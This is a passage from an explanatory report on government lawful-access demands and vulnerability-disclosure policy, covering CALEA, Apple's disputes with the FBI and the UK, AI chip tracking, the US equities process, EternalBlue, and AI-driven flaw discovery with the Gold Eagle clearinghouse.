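The US wiretap law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), has lasted much longer. Congress passed it in 1994 because the FBI feared that new digital telephone switches would make wiretaps impossible. The law requires carriers to design their networks so that they can pick out a target's calls and deliver them to investigators. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended this requirement to broadband providers and many internet telephone services.

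Under CALEA, the carrier controls the wiretapping capability. Investigators need a court order or other legal authority for each wiretap, and one of the carrier's employees must take part in activating it, so the FBI cannot switch it on from outside. The law requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. CALEA therefore doesn't help investigators read messages protected by end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys.

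In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders misused such a system, using the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Those functions had come with a software upgrade, although Vodafone had not bought the program that carriers use to manage them.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between attempts.

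On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the phone's software without these protections. The FBI could then have tried passcodes by computer, and a four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple would have controlled this capability, because iPhones accept only software with Apple's digital signature.

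The FBI said it wanted access to one phone. Apple replied that the software would work on other phones too, that police and prosecutors would soon ask for it again, and that criminals and foreign governments would try to obtain it. Both descriptions were fair, because the order covered a single device but prosecutors elsewhere already had many locked iPhones they wanted opened.

No higher court settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party had offered another method, and a week later it reported that it had got into the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not pursued all its own options before going to court. One FBI unit chief had been unhappy that a colleague found an outside vendor, because that ended the case against Apple. At least some officials apparently wanted a legal precedent as well as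 the phone's data.

### Two arguments about exceptional access

Governments argue that encryption should not put evidence beyond the reach of a judge. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car and that "the online world is no different". Terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals use encrypted services. For some offences, such as the private exchange of abuse images, the messages may be the main evidence.

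It is much harder to measure how much evidence investigators lose to encryption. The European Commission says that about 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, but this includes evidence that police obtain without difficulty. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted some devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000. Even with a correct count, nobody could tell how many cases failed, because nobody knows what was on the devices.

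The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze. They assumed for the sake of argument that the authorities would act lawfully, and asked how exceptional access would affect security.

First, exceptional access would reverse the good practice of deleting each key soon after use. Many modern systems do this, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last month's messages. A system that must let police read those messages later has to keep a key somewhere. Second, exceptional access would add complexity, and engineers would find it hard to test features they had to keep secret. Third, whoever held the keys or credentials would become an unusually attractive target, because one successful break-in could expose millions of people.

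Abelson and colleagues also raised a problem that better engineering cannot solve. A messaging company with customers in a hundred countries would face demands from many governments, and it would struggle to explain why it gave access to British police but not to Chinese police.

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tried to answer some of these objections. They suggested that a messaging service could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, without anyone having to weaken the cipher or store a master key. But the service would have to hide the extra participant from the suspect, so no user could be sure that the list of participants was accurate. According to Martin, the officials accepted that the details of any exceptional access scheme would probably become public.

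### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other American carriers, and might have reached the systems the carriers used for court-authorised wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

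Data about wiretaps is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it can show which of its agents the FBI has identified.

The episode supports the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* about attractive targets. Congress wrote safeguards into CALEA, and the carriers are large companies with security departments, yet a foreign state still obtained information meant for American investigators. The British argument about homes and parcels leaves out that a search warrant for one house does not require every builder to install a second door, whereas CALEA puts a wiretap capability into every carrier's network.

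Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence on other points. According to government advisories, the hackers mainly exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment. The advisories do not identify the wiretap systems as the way in, and hackers with that much control could have stolen call records even without CALEA. The case also cannot show how well anyone would guard master keys to encrypted messages, because the carriers held none. It has no bearing on how many crimes go unsolved for lack of evidence.

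It did affect official advice. In December 2024 CISA told people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. An FBI official giving similar advice recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling in November.

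### Britain's notices to Apple

By then, the UK government was trying to preserve access to data that Apple's customers store online. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups and can decrypt them when it receives a valid legal demand. Customers who turn on an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keep the keys to most of their iCloud data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

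Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and reading a customer's data requires a separate warrant or other authority. The government's spokesperson said that Apple's notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help. But Apple has no such ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, and would have to redesign the service to get it.

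In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups from users anywhere in the world. Later that month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users. It also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The advocacy groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claim with two individuals.

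The United States objected, and on 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order, issued in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this order covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

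In a ruling on secrecy on 19 November 2026, the tribunal's three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Its terms are still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline.

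### How secrecy makes an ordered weakness deniable

A company that receives a British notice may not reveal its existence or contents without the home secretary's permission, and the government neither confirms nor denies that any particular notice exists. The Record pointed out during the first case that Apple could not have said a notice was its reason for withdrawing the feature, even if it was.

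At first, the government also wanted to keep the lawsuit secret. It argued that publishing even the parties' names would damage national security, according to Singh and Johnson, the judges who heard the application in March 2025 and disagreed. The tribunal then planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", so lawyers would argue about a notice that nobody in the room officially acknowledged. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that this forced the parties to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist".

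The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. Before the September 2026 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Members of Congress had earlier asked to discuss the notice, but the tribunal said it had no power to grant the request, Computer Weekly reported.

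Unlike the Debian error or Dual EC, a legally ordered weakness can be deniable without looking like a mistake, because the people who know about it commit an offence or break a legal duty if they talk. A government with a gag order can therefore involve a company's engineers, lawyers and managers.

Customers may also see nothing unusual. Apple withdrew a feature in public, which made people ask why, but another company might quietly keep the keys or never offer the feature. In 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had dropped an earlier plan for end-to-end encrypted backups after the FBI objected, but it could not establish whether the objection was the reason. Companies have ordinary reasons for such a decision, since customers who lose their keys lose their data.

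In Apple's case the secrecy failed quickly, partly because of the government. Articles in *The Times* and the *Financial Times* cited British officials, and Carmichael and colleagues inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. Confirming the notice would therefore tell criminals little they did not already know. The American president also complained on Apple's behalf. A smaller company might never attract such attention. The government can still withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming a notice, as the tribunal noted in 2025.

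### The European Union's search for a method

The European Union has not ordered companies to break encryption. In its April 2025 internal security strategy, the European Commission promised a technology roadmap to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no sign in the June 2025 plan that the Commission would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption.

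The European Commission asked a group of experts in policing, encryption and fundamental rights to deliver conclusions by 2026. Wahl (2025) also lists the aim of equipping Europol, the EU's police agency, with new decryption capabilities from 2030. These could be better tools for breaking into seized devices, which would not require manufacturers to weaken anything.

The Commission's published plans describe what a solution should achieve but don't name a technology that would achieve it. A writer at CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, complained that officials were hoping for a "magic bullet". In an open letter published by EDRi, *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025), 39 organisations and 43 experts asked for a role in the work.

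The European Parliament has been more protective of encryption. In July 2026 it agreed to extend temporary rules that let platforms voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse. Its version excludes end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026).

### Location checks on AI chips

American lawmakers now want hardware that would let the authorities locate AI chips. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

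The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to guard against this. One method is a timed signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, but outsiders must not be able to forge the reply or use the same channel to control the chip.

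Chinese officials treated the idea as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for sale in China under the export rules. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and said US experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

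In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had backdoors or kill switches. He argued that such mechanisms would give hackers and hostile states a target, and cited the Clipper chip as the precedent. A week later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The trackers were separate from the chips and aimed at suspected smugglers, so the report did not contradict Nvidia's denial, but it did little to reassure Chinese buyers.

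The accusation remains unproven. China also had commercial reasons to make it, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia cannot easily prove its innocence, because customers cannot fully inspect a chip's billions of transistors or the manufacturer-controlled software it runs.

The chip industry has also disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

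The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic inspections could satisfy the definition, so the law might not add any new function to the chips. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection.

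On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress still had to vote on the package. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

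An openly required location check is not a backdoor, because buyers know about it. It could become one if the manufacturer or an intruder secretly gave it other functions, such as shutting the chip down. The takeover of the backdoor in Juniper's firewalls shows that this is a realistic concern.

### Access to AI assistants

No public proposal for lawful access to AI assistants would weaken a model itself. Investigators have so far wanted the logs, which they can obtain under existing law. Most providers store these logs in a form the provider can read. OpenAI, for example, says it discloses conversation content in response to a valid warrant. In May 2025 a federal court went further in a copyright case and ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that ended in September. Neither the warrants nor the order required OpenAI to change how its models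 behave.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned which military uses of its models the company would permit, and not a hidden way into them.

Demands could change if providers can no longer read what their customers write. *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026), from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes the centre's assessment with Europol of technologies such as AI and encrypted computing, which can process data without revealing it to the operator. If investigators could not read the logs, they might ask a provider to keep extra copies or to send one suspect a modified assistant, much as the FBI asked Apple for modified software. An assistant that can open a user's email and files would be a particularly useful place to intervene, because it has access to messages after the user's device has decrypted them.

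British law might already allow such an order. The Investigatory Powers Act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications, which could cover many AI assistants. The same secrecy rule would apply to their providers, so a government could have issued a secret notice even though none has publicly proposed one.

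## How governments decide whether to keep a software flaw secret

Programmers leave many flaws in software by accident, so a government that wants to get into other people's computers does not have to plant one or order one planted. An agency that finds or buys a flaw can keep it secret.

Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and two colleagues argued in 2014 that police should exploit existing flaws instead of making companies build in access, because using an existing flaw adds no new weakness to anyone's system. But they also wanted police to report each flaw to the manufacturer straight away. Fixes take time to reach users, so investigators could often keep using the flaw after reporting it. Intelligence agencies tend to want to use a flaw for longer, sometimes for years.

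American hospitals, power companies and government departments run much the same software as foreign armies, so a flaw the NSA keeps secret to get into foreign networks may also let foreign hackers into American ones. Officials call these competing interests "equities" and a procedure for weighing them an "equities process".

### The American process, step by step

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) traces the process to the NSA's hackers, who found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. Michael Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey is an academic who has studied it for years.

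Agencies agreed on a written version of the process in 2010, but few outsiders knew of it until April 2014. Bloomberg then reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, and had kept it secret. The White House denied this, and Daniel published a list of the questions officials asked before keeping a flaw secret. The government published the full unclassified charter in November 2017. By then, as The Washington Times (2017) noted, it had lost control of classified hacking tools, and other people had used them in attacks around the world.

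The process starts when an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. The White House charter covers commercial and open-source software, the government's own systems, and the control systems that run factories and power stations. The agency sends a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to a secretariat run by the NSA. The agency can recommend disclosing the flaw or "restricting" it, which means keeping it secret.

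The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists from the agencies concerned have seven business days to find a compromise. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

The board meets monthly and includes ten departments and agencies: Defense (including the NSA and US Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, and the White House budget office. A White House official directs the process.

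On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, what damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, including whether they have another way to get the same information. It also has to consider what would happen to the government's relations with companies and other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The charter doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two conscientious boards could decide the same case differently.

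If the board's members cannot agree, they vote. An agency can contest the result, which sends the case to senior officials through the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or advising some organisations on how to protect themselves without telling them what the flaw is. It must review every restricted flaw each year until someone fixes it or it becomes public.

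Treasury, Commerce and Energy sit on the board and have little use for exploits, so its membership doesn't obviously favour the intelligence agencies. But those departments depend heavily on the submitting agency's account of a flaw, and the NSA, which probably submits more flaws than anyone else, also keeps the records. The process is set by executive policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

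### What the board never reviews

The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners and flaws used in certain sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details. Each agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them directly to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone but did not buy the technical details of the method. It then said it knew too little about any underlying flaw to submit it for review. Companies that sell exploits have a strong reason to insist on such terms, because a flaw loses most of its value once the manufacturer learns of it. An agency can therefore avoid review by buying the use of a flaw without learning how it works.

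The charter's definition of a vulnerability excludes badly configured equipment, the misuse of a feature that works as designed, and products that never had any security. It includes flaws in NSA-approved cryptography, but other agencies must report these to the NSA, which then submits them itself. That arrangement is uncomfortable given the suspicion that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC.

### The published counts

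Official figures are scarce. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It said manufacturers had fixed some of the rest before it could notify them, and that it had kept the others secret for national security reasons.

The percentage comes without a total, so the nine per cent could be nine flaws or nine hundred. It also treats all flaws alike, so the agency could have disclosed hundreds of minor ones and kept the few that gave access to every Windows computer. The percentage doesn't show when the agency disclosed the flaws, either. Reuters reported at the time, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used a flaw first and told the manufacturer afterwards.

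To get better figures, Congress in 2019 required an annual report with an unclassified section. The journalist Kim Zetter published the first such count in February 2025. The government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten that it had reviewed and kept secret in earlier years, so reviews of restricted flaws apparently do sometimes change the outcome. The document did not give the number of flaws still secret, or how long the ten had been kept secret.

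Outsiders have tried to estimate how many flaws the NSA keeps secret. Fortune (2016) described a talk by an academic who had studied interviews, public documents and budget information. Many in his audience guessed hundreds, but he concluded that the agency probably held dozens. Soon after the talk, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had stolen from the NSA. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took the leak as proof that official assurances about disclosure were untrue. Both views can be true, because a few dozen flaws in the right products could give access to most of the world's computers.

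### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, one of the tools in the Shadow Brokers' collection, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. One former employee said the intelligence it produced was "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

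The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue only after the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. Within days, according to The Hacker News, researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of Windows computers infected with DoublePulsar, a suspected NSA implant from the same leak.

On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, Russian military hackers launched NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread, partly through EternalBlue, to companies around the world,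 including the shipping firm Maersk. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, said both attacks added to the pressure that led to the charter's release that November.

Earlier disclosure by the NSA would have given administrators years instead of weeks to install a fix before WannaCry, and criminals would have had to write the exploit themselves. It would not have saved everyone. The NSA's defenders can point out that Microsoft's fix had been available for two months and the victims had not installed it. Some ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft had stopped issuing routine fixes for them.

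The NSA may also have lost its advantage by using its tools, since anyone monitoring a target's network can see the exploits used against it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used a version of DoublePulsar by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group delivered it with an exploit for a Windows flaw that other NSA tools also used. Symantec thought the group had most likely watched an NSA attack and copied it.

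### How long a secret flaw stays secret

The argument for keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely rediscovery is, meaning that someone else finds the flaw independently. If nobody else will find it, disclosing it protects no one. Rediscovery can happen quickly. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

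Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the chance that outsiders will find a secret flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of an underlying flaw and its public disclosure. After one year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock. On these figures, disclosing a flaw would protect people only modestly, and keeping it secret looks fairly safe.

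Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, came closer to the opposite conclusion. They searched the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL for flaws that two different people had reported. In the corrected version, published in October, they used about 2,600 flaws and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The first version, from July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and, as Naked Security reported, put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, figures that still circulate. They revised them after finding that Google's automatic testing system had created many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records and that some others were repeat reports from the same person.

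In July, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate does not appear in the October abstract, and the authors removed a thought experiment about flaws held by the intelligence agencies from the paper.

A simple formula shows what the rates mean for a flaw that an agency holds for several years. If outsiders have the same chance *r* of finding it each year, the chance that they still haven't found it after *t* years is

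(1 − r)^t

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, October) | 51% | 26% |
| 20% (top of the July range) | 33% | 11% |

The middle row is approximate because it treats 12.7% as a yearly rate, when it is the share of all recorded flaws that a second person reported, over periods of different lengths. Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification. At 5.7% a year, a flaw would last about 17 years on average, far longer than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found. With an average life of 6.9 years, the chance that a flaw is still secret after five years drops to 48%.

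The studies also looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's flaws came from people who develop working exploits, so they are probably closer to what an intelligence agency holds. Bug trackers contain many flaws that ordinary testing can find, which should raise the rediscovery rate. But a manufacturer usually fixes a flaw soon after it is reported, leaving little time for a second person to find it. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month. Nobody can tell from these records how many people would have found the same flaw if it had gone unfixed for five years.

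There is little other evidence. Herr and colleagues cite a 2005 study of Microsoft's security bulletins that found a rediscovery rate of just under 8%. They also note that someone else had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, but warn against concluding much from such a small sample. Practitioners also disagree. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, said that in his experience a zero-day lasted about a year on average and three at most.

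Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, an agency that holds 50 flaws should expect outsiders to find about three of them each year, and has only about a 5% chance of losing none. The formula also leaves out theft. A 5% yearly risk of theft would lower the 75% in the table to 58%. A thief is likely to take many exploits at once, as the Shadow Brokers did, so an agency can lose years of work in one incident.

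### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain published its own equities process in November 2018. GCHQ runs it, and the default is to disclose flaws. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If the panel cannot agree, or wants to keep the flaw secret, the case goes to a board chaired by a senior official, normally from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The hardest cases can go to the head of the centre, then to the director of GCHQ and possibly the foreign secretary. Officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

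The British process also exempts some flaws, such as those that an ally has already considered under a similar procedure and those in products that the manufacturer no longer supports. It differs from the American process mainly in that fewer departments outside the intelligence community take part, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent judge, oversees it.

The American and British processes deal with flaws the state already knows about, while China's government requires others to report the flaws they know about. Under regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in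 Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports made under it reach organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts much of China's hacking. Neither showed that a particular report had led to an exploit. China has published no equivalent of the American charter, so nothing on the public record obliges its intelligence services to consider the defensive benefits of fixing a flaw.

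The European Union also requires reports, but only of flaws that attackers are already using. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must notify the authorities of an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours. The act set 11 September 2026 as the start date. Reports go to a national incident-response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a government has been exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer could end up reporting that government's operation.

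During negotiations over the act in 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give many governments access to a running list of unfixed flaws. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

### AI and the supply of flaws

All these procedures date from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person weeks or months. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests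 had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to large software companies and other organisations so they could fix their products first. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws.

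AI changes the calculation for a government that keeps flaws secret. The rediscovery studies measured how often human researchers, using the tools of the time, found the same flaw. Many organisations can now run similar models over the same code, and those models will tend to find the same flaws. Nobody has published a new rediscovery rate. If it rose to 50% a year, a flaw would have only a 3% chance of staying exclusive for five years. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises this possibility, and *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

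An old stock of secret flaws is therefore now worth less, but a government with a good model can find new ones faster. Fixes can also lag behind discovery. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in September that Project Glasswing had disclosed 2,300 flaws to 392 open-source projects, and that 421 of the flaws (18%) had known fixes. Large companies have trouble keeping up too. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. The following month, a manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap.

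For at least the next few years, attackers may have more flaws they can use, though each will stay usable for less time. A spy agency could rely less on a prized exploit like EternalBlue and more on a steady supply of recent flaws that manufacturers know about but have not yet fixed. The American equities process can do little about these flaws, because its main remedy is telling the manufacturer. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects widespread flaws to drive incidents again, as they did in 2003. That year the SQL Slammer worm disrupted the internet, and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week.

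American officials noticed the conflict of interest at once. *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (Defense One, 2026) cites a person familiar with the intelligence agencies' thinking, who said they wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find flaws in networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, predicted "a real equity conversation". She said that if the government exploits something in an adversary's network, it must be able to defend American infrastructure against the same thing.

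Healey and Daniel argue that AI is discovering so many software flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Under the charter, specialists have up to seven business days to work on a disagreement before it goes to a board that meets monthly. At that pace, the board can deal with dozens of disputed flaws a year, and perhaps hundreds. Project Glasswing verified an average of roughly 700 flaws a day. Those belonged mostly to companies and open-source projects, and would not have gone to the board. But if the NSA found even one per cent as many, officials would have to decide most cases by a general rule, such as disclosing every flaw in widely used American software, or let a computer sort them.

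An article presented in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) argues that offensive and defensive interests are coming into sharper conflict as the United States and China both develop AI for finding flaws. It calls for governments, vendors and emergency-response organisations to coordinate disclosure across borders. China's ban on sharing unpublished flaws abroad would make that difficult.

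### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response has been a new clearinghouse for flaws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 2(d) requires the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that choose to take part. It would coordinate the search for flaws, check the results and help distribute fixes. The secretary must consult the national cyber director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War (through the director of the NSA). Section 3 gives the NSA further duties in assessing what AI models can do.

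The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and specialists then contact whoever maintains the product. Gold Eagle is also meant to give federal agencies and the operators of critical systems verified information about flaws, according to a law firm's guide, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

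A month after the launch, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) reported that security specialists were doubtful. Several said most researchers would keep reporting flaws directly to manufacturers. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of an AI security company, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, saw real value in a body that checked reports before they reached overworked programmers. But she doubted that Carnegie Mellon's team had enough analysts, and said that a central store of unfixed flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". The theft of the NSA's tools supports her concern about such a store.

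Her warning was about outsiders, but the government's own hackers might also want the reports. Neither the executive order nor any public rule written specifically for Gold Eagle stops an agency from using them offensively.

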